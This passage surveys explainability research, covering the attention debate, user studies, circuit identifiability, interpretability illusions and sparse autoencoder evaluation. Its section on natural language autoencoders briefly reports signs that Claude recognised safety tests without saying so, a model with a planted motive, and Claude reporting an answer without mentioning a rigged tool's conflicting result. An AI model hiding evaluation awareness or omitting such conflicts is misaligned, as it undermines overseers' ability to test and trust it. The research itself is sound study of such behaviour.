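The case for putting an explanation's truth before its intelligibility is that people are poor judges of whether it is true. If a model labelled "The film was not good" as negative, most readers would accept the explanation that "not" reversed the meaning of "good", because they read the sentence that way themselves. They would accept it even if the model had only learned that "not" is common in bad reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg described this gap between an explanation's plausibility to people and its faithfulness to the model.

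Circuit researchers also want explanations that people can understand, or a full record of the network's arithmetic would satisfy them. They mostly assume the reader is a specialist with time to study the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept this assumption in research that aims only at scientific understanding, but criticize methods that promise to help doctors, developers or other users. They also think an explanation that claims to describe a model has to be faithful to it, but that faithfulness is rarely enough.

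*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that any explanation of a complex model that is simple enough for people to understand will misrepresent the model. It recommends that experts instead test and certify a system's outputs, much as doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully knowing how it works.

The dilemma seems too strong, because an explanation can leave out details and still be accurate. For example, "The bank's model refused you mainly because of a missed payment" could be true of a model with billions of weights. The argument, like Rudin's, works better against explanations meant to imitate the whole model.

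### The attention debate

In 2019, language researchers debated this issue with regard to attention weights. Attention gives each word a weight, and the weights sum to 1, so highlighting the words with the largest weights produces something like a saliency map without extra computation. Many papers had presented such maps as explanations.

The main experiments used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and were common before transformers. The network computes a vector *hₜ* for each word and bases its prediction on their weighted average:

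*prediction = σ(θ · Σ αₜhₜ)*

Here *αₜ* is the attention weight on word *t*, *θ* is a set of learned output weights, and σ turns the result into a probability.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They first compared how attention and gradients ranked the words in a text, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged about 0.35 on sentences from film reviews and 0.07 on baseball posts in a task that distinguished them from hockey posts. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlations were about 0.6 and 0.79.

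They then shuffled the attention weights 100 times for each text. In one negative review, the word "waste" had stood out with a high weight, and the model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights typically changed that probability by 0.006. Finally, they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01. For this review, they found a set that emphasised "was" instead of "waste", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

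For many texts in every dataset, the attention could be changed with little effect on the prediction. Exceptions included hospital records of patients with diabetes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and changing the attention tended to change the prediction.

A likely reason for the general result is that each vector in a recurrent network already contains information about neighbouring words. The vector at "was" can contain much of the information about "waste" that the model needs. That would also explain why attention agreed better with gradients in the model that kept words separate.

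Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had overridden the attention weights separately for each text, even though the network learns to compute them together with everything else. Weights that no trained network would produce are a weak alternative to the real ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention only has to provide *an* explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

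Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. In the first, they forced the model to give every word equal attention. This barely reduced performance on two news datasets, so they dropped both, since attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it. In the second, they retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. It was surprisingly stable for film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

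Then they trained a complete rival model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words:

*loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention*

The constant λ sets how strongly training pushes the rival model's attention away from the original's. On full-length film reviews, one rival performed as well as the original, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.905 against 0.902. Its attention differed from the original's by 0.615, close to the measure's maximum of 0.693.

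In their last test, they took attention weights from various models and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights identify informative words, they should help this network too. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Film-review sentences | Diabetes records | Anaemia records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.863 | 0.812 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
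| Learned by the simple network | 0.888 | 0.817 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.905 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Rival model | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original model's attention weights helped the simple network most on three of the four datasets, while the rival model's weights usually hurt its performance. On the anaemia records, the rival's weights helped just as much, but they had also stayed closer to the original's.

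So attention had learned something about which words matter for the task. But a word can be good evidence for a label even if the recurrent model didn't use it, and the simple network doesn't show which words that model used. The rival model is the more direct test of faithfulness, and its success supports Jain and Wallace.

Wiegreffe and Pinter disagree with Jain and Wallace much less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what people mean by "explanation". If it means a plausible rationale, the existence of other rationales is no objection, and researchers have to ask people whether they find it convincing, which neither paper did. If it means a faithful account of what led to the prediction, they agreed that the rival models should make researchers cautious. Jain and Wallace had already conceded that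 gradients aren't ground truth either, and that a prediction might have several good explanations.

Later researchers tried to improve on raw attention. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) cites an experiment that removed words until the model's decision flipped. In that experiment, attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) reports that others asked why attention needed to be faithful when saliency methods already existed.

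Recent papers still differ on how far attention explains a model's output. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, and tests it by removing the highest-scoring sentences. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why language models sometimes use a word after being told not to. When the forbidden word was a very likely answer, the average attention on "Do not" was 0.006 whether or not the model obeyed. The paper warns that attention indicates how a model routes information, but not necessarily which information it uses.

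### Experiments with users

One way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants in one test studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output on new examples without explanations. In the other test, they saw an example with the model's prediction and an explanation, then predicted the model's output on an altered version of the example.

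Hase and Bansal found very few cases in which explanations clearly improved people's ability to predict a model. LIME helped when the model used tables of data, and a method based on prototypes helped people predict outputs on altered examples. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones helped, so asking people whether they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing their understanding.

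*Explain, Edit, and Understand* cites a similar failure for systems that answer questions about pictures, where highlighting parts of the image didn't help people predict the answers. It also cites a more favourable study, in which people guessed a model's output from the explanation alone. That test is easier to pass, because an explanation can reveal the output without helping anyone predict what the model will do with a new input.

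An explanation can also help people predict a model without helping them judge when it is wrong. In experiments published in 2021 by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants could see its formula. Those who saw the two-fact formula were best at predicting the model. But seeing the formula made people worse at noticing when the model was badly wrong, apparently because they had too much information to process. The formula was completely faithful, so unfaithful explanations can't be the only cause of misplaced trust.

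Afroogh and colleagues report more evidence that explanations fail to protect people from bad advice. In one study they cite, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A biased AI system lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when it gave no explanations and by 9.1 points when it did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations don't seem to have caused the drop, but they didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias.

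The evidence of harm is stronger for language models. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that adding explanations to a model's answers made people rely more on those answers, right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. The model wrote these explanations as supporting details for its answers, so the result applies more to fluent text than to attributions or circuits.

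### How often researchers involve people

Few papers include experiments of this kind. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers. They later asked the same questions about papers from CVPR and ACL, the leading conferences in computer vision and natural language processing.

| The paper claims to | Machine learning conferences | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
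|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| Test faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Conduct a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Define explainability or interpretability formally | 11% | 0% | 4% |

Researchers test faithfulness about five times as often as they test anything on people, at least in machine learning. They usually test faithfulness without a formal definition of their goal, which helps explain why "faithful" has so many meanings.

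The figures are rough. They count what papers claim, and the team checked only 25 of the language model's more than 12,000 answers, agreeing with 22. A 12% error rate could badly distort the figure for something that only 11% of papers do, and with so few checks the true error rate could easily be twice as high. The percentages are also unweighted averages over six conferences, one of which took place in 2025, although the stated period is 2023–2024. The sample leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so it describes the habits of machine learning researchers, not of everyone who works on explanations.

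Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on finished models. Twenty-four had used attribution, with 16 different techniques between them. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it.

Fifteen of the 34 said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality, and the same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Four ran a user study. Eight didn't check correctness, including five who assumed the explanations were right because they matched their expectations. Yet 26 said the methods helped them significantly or moderately.

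Some of those 26 may be right, since an explanation can suggest a bug that a developer then confirms by other means. But Hase and Bansal's experiment is a reason not to treat their satisfaction as proof that they are. The survey was also small, and about 71% of its respondents were academics. People who like explanations may have been more willing to answer. Only four respondents had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey provides little evidence of how useful people find circuits.

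### Turning activations into sentences

Researchers at Anthropic have since developed a method whose output anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation vector and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training makes the recovered vector as close as possible to the original:

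*loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²*

Here *h* is the activation vector scaled to length 1, *z* is the description, and *R(z)* is the reconstructor's attempt to recover *h* from *z*. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This formula does not require the description to be readable or true. The readability comes largely from an earlier training stage, in which the verbalizer learned to imitate descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude had read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Without this stage, some early versions produced garbled text even while reconstruction improved. The descriptions sound like explanations partly because training began with another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

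The words carry information about the activations. Paraphrasing a description or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the two copies don't seem to be using a secret code. The team also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, reconstructed a vector from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the new line rhymed on "mouse" or "house".

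The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Most false statements are on the right topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Deleting true statements harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but deleting a false statement on the right topic harmed it more than deleting an irrelevant one. Training can therefore reward a false statement for being on the right topic.

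A reader can check a description's claims about the prompt by reading the prompt, but can't check claims about what the model left unsaid this way. In safety tests, the descriptions often indicated that Claude had recognised it was being tested but hadn't said so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check this directly, so they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. In each evaluation, such descriptions became less common or stayed at the same level. This is some evidence that the descriptions were right, but a verbalizer that only reacted to artificial-looking prompts would produce the same pattern.

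Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their technique a "black box, non-mechanistic method". It can't identify which part of an activation led to a statement, and the verbalizer might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. It also describes one activation at a time, so it leaves out the algorithm that connects them. It doesn't give a mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the method as one that "does speak for itself". It also warns that the descriptions can be wrong, and says that the company looks for themes and seeks other evidence.

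The method doesn't clearly meet the human-centred standard either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied mainly on AI graders and on AI agents that investigated a model with a planted motive. Those tests show that the descriptions contain useful information, but not that reading them helps people predict Claude's behaviour. Given Hase and Bansal's results, readability alone is weak evidence that the descriptions help people do this.

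Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions to suggest hypotheses. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. The team checked this with an attribution graph, which showed that both numbers influenced the output but 491 had the stronger effect. A reader could understand the descriptions without any training, but the evidence that they were right came from a circuit method.

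## Whether a model has one correct explanation

Circuit researchers tend to write about "the circuit" for a task, as if there could be only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) collected such phrases from six papers, including the one on GPT-2 Small's name circuit, but they know of no circuit paper that states the assumption openly.

Realists think a trained network has one correct explanation. In their view, the network carries out a particular algorithm, and the researcher's job is to find it, much as biologists discovered how the heart pumps blood. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of a mechanistic explanation is realist in this sense, since it requires an explanation to refer to things that exist in the network. Pragmatists think of an explanation as a simplified model of the network that answers certain questions. They think several such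 models may be useful, and that the best one depends on what someone wants to predict or change.

Explanations can differ without conflicting. A list of attention heads and a description of the algorithm they carry out can both be true, because they give different levels of detail. The dispute is about competing explanations, which cover the same behaviour at the same level of detail but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

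### When the evidence fits several explanations

An explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out. When several explanations fit equally well, they form what Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. They stress that identifiability concerns what researchers can recover, not what exists. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The filings differed before anyone tested them, so a realist can accept that today's evidence fits many explanations and still believe that only one is true.

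*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper that mostly sides with the pragmatists, distinguishes two reasons why evidence may not identify a single correct explanation. Underspecification means there is too little evidence to choose between explanations. For example, two probes may read sentiment equally well from the sentences a researcher has but disagree on new ones. Overdetermination means the network contains several mechanisms, each of which could produce the behaviour alone.

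A network with two units is enough to show overdetermination. The input *x* is 0 or 1, both units copy it, and the output is the larger of the two:

*a = x, b = x, output = max(a, b)*

When *x* is 1, both units are 1 and so is the output. Removing either *a* or *b*, by setting it to 0, leaves the output at 1 because the other unit is still 1. Removing both makes the output 0. So {a} and {b} are each a sufficient circuit. A researcher who removes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, while one who looks for the smallest part that works alone could report either.

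Further interventions settle the question. Suppose *x* is 0 and a researcher forces one of the units to 1. The table compares the network's output with the output each circuit would give if every unit outside that circuit stayed at 0.

| | x = 1 | x = 0, a forced to 1 | x = 0, b forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {a} | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {b} | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {a, b} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

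Only {a, b} is right every time. A preference for small circuits would have ruled it out and left {a} and {b} tied.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which works through a version of this example, generalises it. Researchers choose a set of questions about the network, a set of allowed explanations, and a measure of error *D*. Each explanation *e* then has a risk:

*risk(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)*

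The explanation is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest risk. In the two-unit network, if the only question is what the network outputs for each *x*, three circuits tie with a risk of zero. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that answer everything correctly. The paper uses this to partly reconcile the two camps. People can choose the questions, but which explanation best answers the chosen questions is a matter of fact.

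### Counting the explanations of small networks

Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Then they looked for explanations in the two ways circuit researchers do.

The researchers ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each one, they tried to read every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, in a way that fitted its activations. Each sub-network had an average of 536 consistent readings, for a total of about 45,500. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for units where swapping activations between inputs had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

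Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of matches with algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match.

These counts probably exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues describe another XOR network in detail, and the algorithms that fitted it included "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". The two use the same pairs of units and differ only in which of a unit's values counts as "yes", so many people would call them one explanation. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a sub-network has few chances to fail. But the search also matched "A or B" equally well to either of two units, which is a difference of substance.

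The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. Méloux and colleagues couldn't search the whole network, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. So if the whole network has any working circuit, it has at least that many. They concede that language models could be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

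### Layers that compensate for each other

Language models contain overlapping mechanisms. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced one layer's attention output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original answer.

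In one example, researchers replaced the attention output at layer 18 of a Chinchilla model, and attention at layer 20 then contributed much more than in the intact model. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the researchers ablated middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss. This resembles the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had suspected that those heads came from dropout, the random switching-off of units during training, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it.

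McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for the answer, the layer that produced it in the intact model or the ones that compensate after the ablation. A realist can reasonably say that layer 18 produced it and layer 20 was a backup. A realist can't say the same about max(a, b), because both units are always active. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to measure what the other components contribute before and after an ablation, not only the output after it.

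### Patches that create the effect they seem to find

An intervention can also change the output by using a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network of three hidden units:

*h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃*

The network outputs *x*, and only *h₃* contributes to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, while the second has a connection but is always 0.

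Suppose a researcher patches from a run with *x* = 5 into a run with *x* = 1, along the direction that weights *h₁* and *h₂* equally. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). The only difference along this direction comes from *h₁*, which is 4 higher in the source run. The patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if *x* had been 5. The patch worked by activating *h₂*, which the network never uses, even though the result makes it look as if the researcher has found where the network stores *x*.

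Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small's name task. They used distributed alignment search, the method that looks for rotations of a network's activations, to find a direction in the layer 8 MLP that appeared to encode the order of the names. Patching along it cut the model's margin in favour of the right name by 46.7%, although patching the entire MLP slightly increased the margin. They then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, which should have made little difference. The cut fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

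This may also explain why ROME could edit facts in layers that tracing hadn't picked out. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes, so an edit can also work through a path the model doesn't normally use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute whether such results are illusions. They object that the definition can also class intuitive, desirable explanations as illusions, and they attribute the cases in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. Wu and Geiger helped to develop distributed alignment search, so they have a stake in the dispute. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the three-unit network, where rotating the coordinates turns the "illusory" direction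 into the real one. But they argue that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

According to Méloux and colleagues, the method is defended partly on the grounds that its explanations still let people predict and control the model. That gives a pragmatist good reason to keep using them, but a realist wants to know whether the model itself uses the direction.

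### Maps powerful enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations and similar linear maps between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without it, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that solves the task, provided that:

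- the possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can
- different inputs give different activations at every layer
- every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output
- the network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps

Roughly, the activations then still identify the input, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's output and set the activations to produce it. The map does the computing, much as an overly powerful probe can learn a task itself.

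In practice, the network didn't need to solve the task to be matched to an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia language models random weights, so the models couldn't do the name task. They then trained non-linear maps to match the models to a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. Swapping activations through these maps had the predicted effect 100% of the time.

The non-linear maps did much worse on names that were absent from their training data, so testing on new inputs is a partial safeguard. Linear maps came close to a perfect match in the 410-million-parameter model only once training had finished, and their accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own. This suggests that linear maps find something the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally, and other researchers have found information that models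 store non-linearly.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had tested many tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise would produce about 50 false discoveries.

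*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations in each layer, and looked for correlations with each sentence's sentiment. Some correlations were significant at the 5% level, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, which the researchers had deliberately left uncorrected. The probe is harder to dismiss. Random weights scramble a sentence but keep much of the information about its words, so "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations. Beating a random guess therefore doesn't show that training taught the model anything about sentiment. It is better to compare the model with a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism in question. The researchers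 trained probes on 100 random copies of BERT and calculated:

*p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)*

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.01. Using 1,000 sentences, probes on the trained BERT easily beat guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, probes on the trained BERT were significantly better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

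In a third test, a probe predicted the locations of places from Pythia-160m's activations. It explained about 45% of the variation using the model's starting vectors, before any transformer layer. This fell to about 38% after the vectors passed through layers with random weights. By the end of the trained layers, the probe did significantly better than with the random ones, so the model had learned something about geography beyond its starting vectors, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

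The paper separates four kinds of failure, which call for different remedies.

| Failure | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | A correlation disappears in a new set of sentences | More data and corrections for multiple tests |
| Misspecification | An account limited to attention heads fits badly because the MLPs do much of the work | Reporting how well the best allowed explanation fits |
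| Non-identifiability | {a} and {b} both reproduce max(a, b) | Better interventions, or fewer allowed explanations |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | A probe can read sentiment, so researchers say the layer computes it | Null models, or a more modest claim |

The random-BERT result combines estimation error with a mismatch between measurement and claim. Null models are a good way to guard against such results, and they take little compute, since 20 random copies are enough to reach the 5% threshold. Adebayo and colleagues' 2018 tests of saliency maps used the same idea. But different null models test different things. Randomising every weight tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the starting vectors tests what the later layers add.

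We can't choose between {a} and {b} by comparing them with any null model. Both reproduce the trained network perfectly, so both would pass any comparison with a network that can't do the task. The same is true of the 85 circuits for XOR.

### Replies open to a realist

A realist can blame these results on weak tests and try to improve the tests. One proposal is to restrict the maps allowed between network and algorithm. Sutter and colleagues' experiments support this, since linear maps didn't match untrained models nearly as well as non-linear maps did. But requiring linear maps isn't enough, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 Small was linear, and Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches using plain groups of units, without rotation.

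Testing explanations with more demanding interventions has worked better. It singled out {a, b} in the two-unit network and exposed the misleading direction in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which checks for backup mechanisms, would also reject {a}. But all 159 matches for XOR had already passed every swap that Méloux and colleagues tried. In a large model whose backup mechanisms depend on the input, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the candidate explanations.

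Ayonrinde and Jaburi would also judge explanations by virtues such as simplicity. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. When two explanations are mirror images, like {a} and {b}, we can't choose between them by any preference that applies equally to all units.

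Changing the network may help more. Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on one to six logic gates at once, expecting networks with more gates to compute to use their units more efficiently. The number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four, and then levelled off. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, which have smaller circuits than ordinary models, might also have fewer explanations, though a small circuit isn't necessarily the only one.

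These experiments are much stronger evidence against current tests than against realism. Every weight and activation in these networks is known exactly, and the correct account of the two-unit case is that both units do the job. How much harm an incomplete account does depends on its use. An account that names only {a} or only {b} is enough to predict the network's output, but someone who wants to disable the behaviour has to know about both units.

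## Whether success on practical tasks is the test of an explanation

When several explanations fit the evidence, researchers could prefer the one that lets them do something useful. The best-documented test of this idea involves sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break a model's activations into units that people can often name. Circuit researchers hoped these units would be the parts that make up a network's computations. Concept researchers liked getting a list of concepts without having to write one in advance. SAEs have done much better by some standards than by others, and the results helped divide the circuit community over its goals.

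### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many circuit researchers think a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in activation space, and that this is why single neurons respond to unrelated things. This works when only a few properties are present at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to recover those directions.

Its encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list of unit values *z*, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the list:

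*z = f(Ex + b)*

*x̂ = Dz + c*

Training determines *E*, *D*, *b* and *c*. The function *f* makes most of the values zero, for example by replacing every negative number with zero. Each unit has its own direction, a column of *D*, so the rebuilt vector is a weighted sum of a few directions plus a constant. The list is often 16 to 64 times as long as the vector. In Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, each activation vector has 2,304 numbers, so an SAE whose list is 32 times as long has 73,728 units.

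The standard loss adds a reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty:

*loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ| ]*

A larger λ means fewer active units and a less accurate copy. Some newer designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active units directly.

Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and the SAE has units with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the vector (3, 4) exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single unit, so training favours the single unit. Suppose also that the first direction stands for negation and the second for praise, and that the network produced its vector for "not good" by adding them. An SAE trained on many such sentences could still learn a single "not good" unit, because the penalty is lower. A low loss therefore shows that the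 units summarise the activations well, but it doesn't show that the network uses those units.

### Reconstruction

Developers have mostly compared SAEs by how much of the variation in activations they preserve at a given level of sparsity:

*explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)*

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high value means that an SAE has found the right directions. They made artificial activations by mixing 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They then gave four SAE designs exactly 3,200 units and the correct level of sparsity.

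When every direction was equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, found close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while the fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some directions were much rarer than others, as real concepts probably are, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

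The rarest directions appeared only about three times in a million examples, so they would have been hard for any method to find. The other designs' failure when directions were equally common is more damaging, because TopK's success shows that those designs could have found the answer.

Researchers also run the model on rebuilt activations and measure how much of its performance survives. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier online dialogue between researchers, includes an argument that such percentages make an explanation look better than it is. On a scale from a badly damaged model to GPT-4, GPT-2 Small is already most of the way up. By one participant's rough estimate, an explanation that recovers less than 98% of GPT-4's performance brings it down to the level of GPT-3.5, so it could leave out everything that makes GPT-4 worth worrying about. Another participant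 replied that the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places where only the larger model gets something right. An explanation might then capture them without reaching 99%, though on either view the percentage alone doesn't show what an explanation has left out.

### Automated descriptions

People can't name tens of thousands of units by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages that strongly activate a unit and write a short description. They score the description in one of three ways:

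- simulation: a model uses the description to predict the unit's activation at each word, and the score is the correlation with the real activations
- detection: a model picks out the passages that contain activating words
- fuzzing: a model sees passages with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activated the unit

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether an untrained network would score lower than a trained one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 units from each SAE and to complete the fuzzing test.

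For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest models, which fits an earlier Anthropic finding that such scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. In a control condition that gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still responds fairly consistently to each occurrence of a word, so an SAE can find a unit for that word. In an untrained copy of the largest Pythia, one unit responded to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. That unit is easy to describe, but it reflects the text rather than anything the model has learned.

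Heap and colleagues also measured how widely a unit's activity spreads over different words:

*entropy = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ*

Here *pₜ* is word *t*'s share of the unit's total activation. A unit that responds to one word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, while units in random networks mostly kept responding to one word or a few. So SAEs did find something different in trained networks, but the average description score didn't reflect it. Heap and colleagues conclude only that high scores don't show that an SAE has found learned computation.

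Korznikov and colleagues left the trained model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one version, each unit's direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The table compares their partly random baselines with ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Part-random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
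| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change, so these units could still learn something. But if training an SAE finds a network's real parts, restricting the training this severely should have worsened the results much more than it did.

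### Prediction

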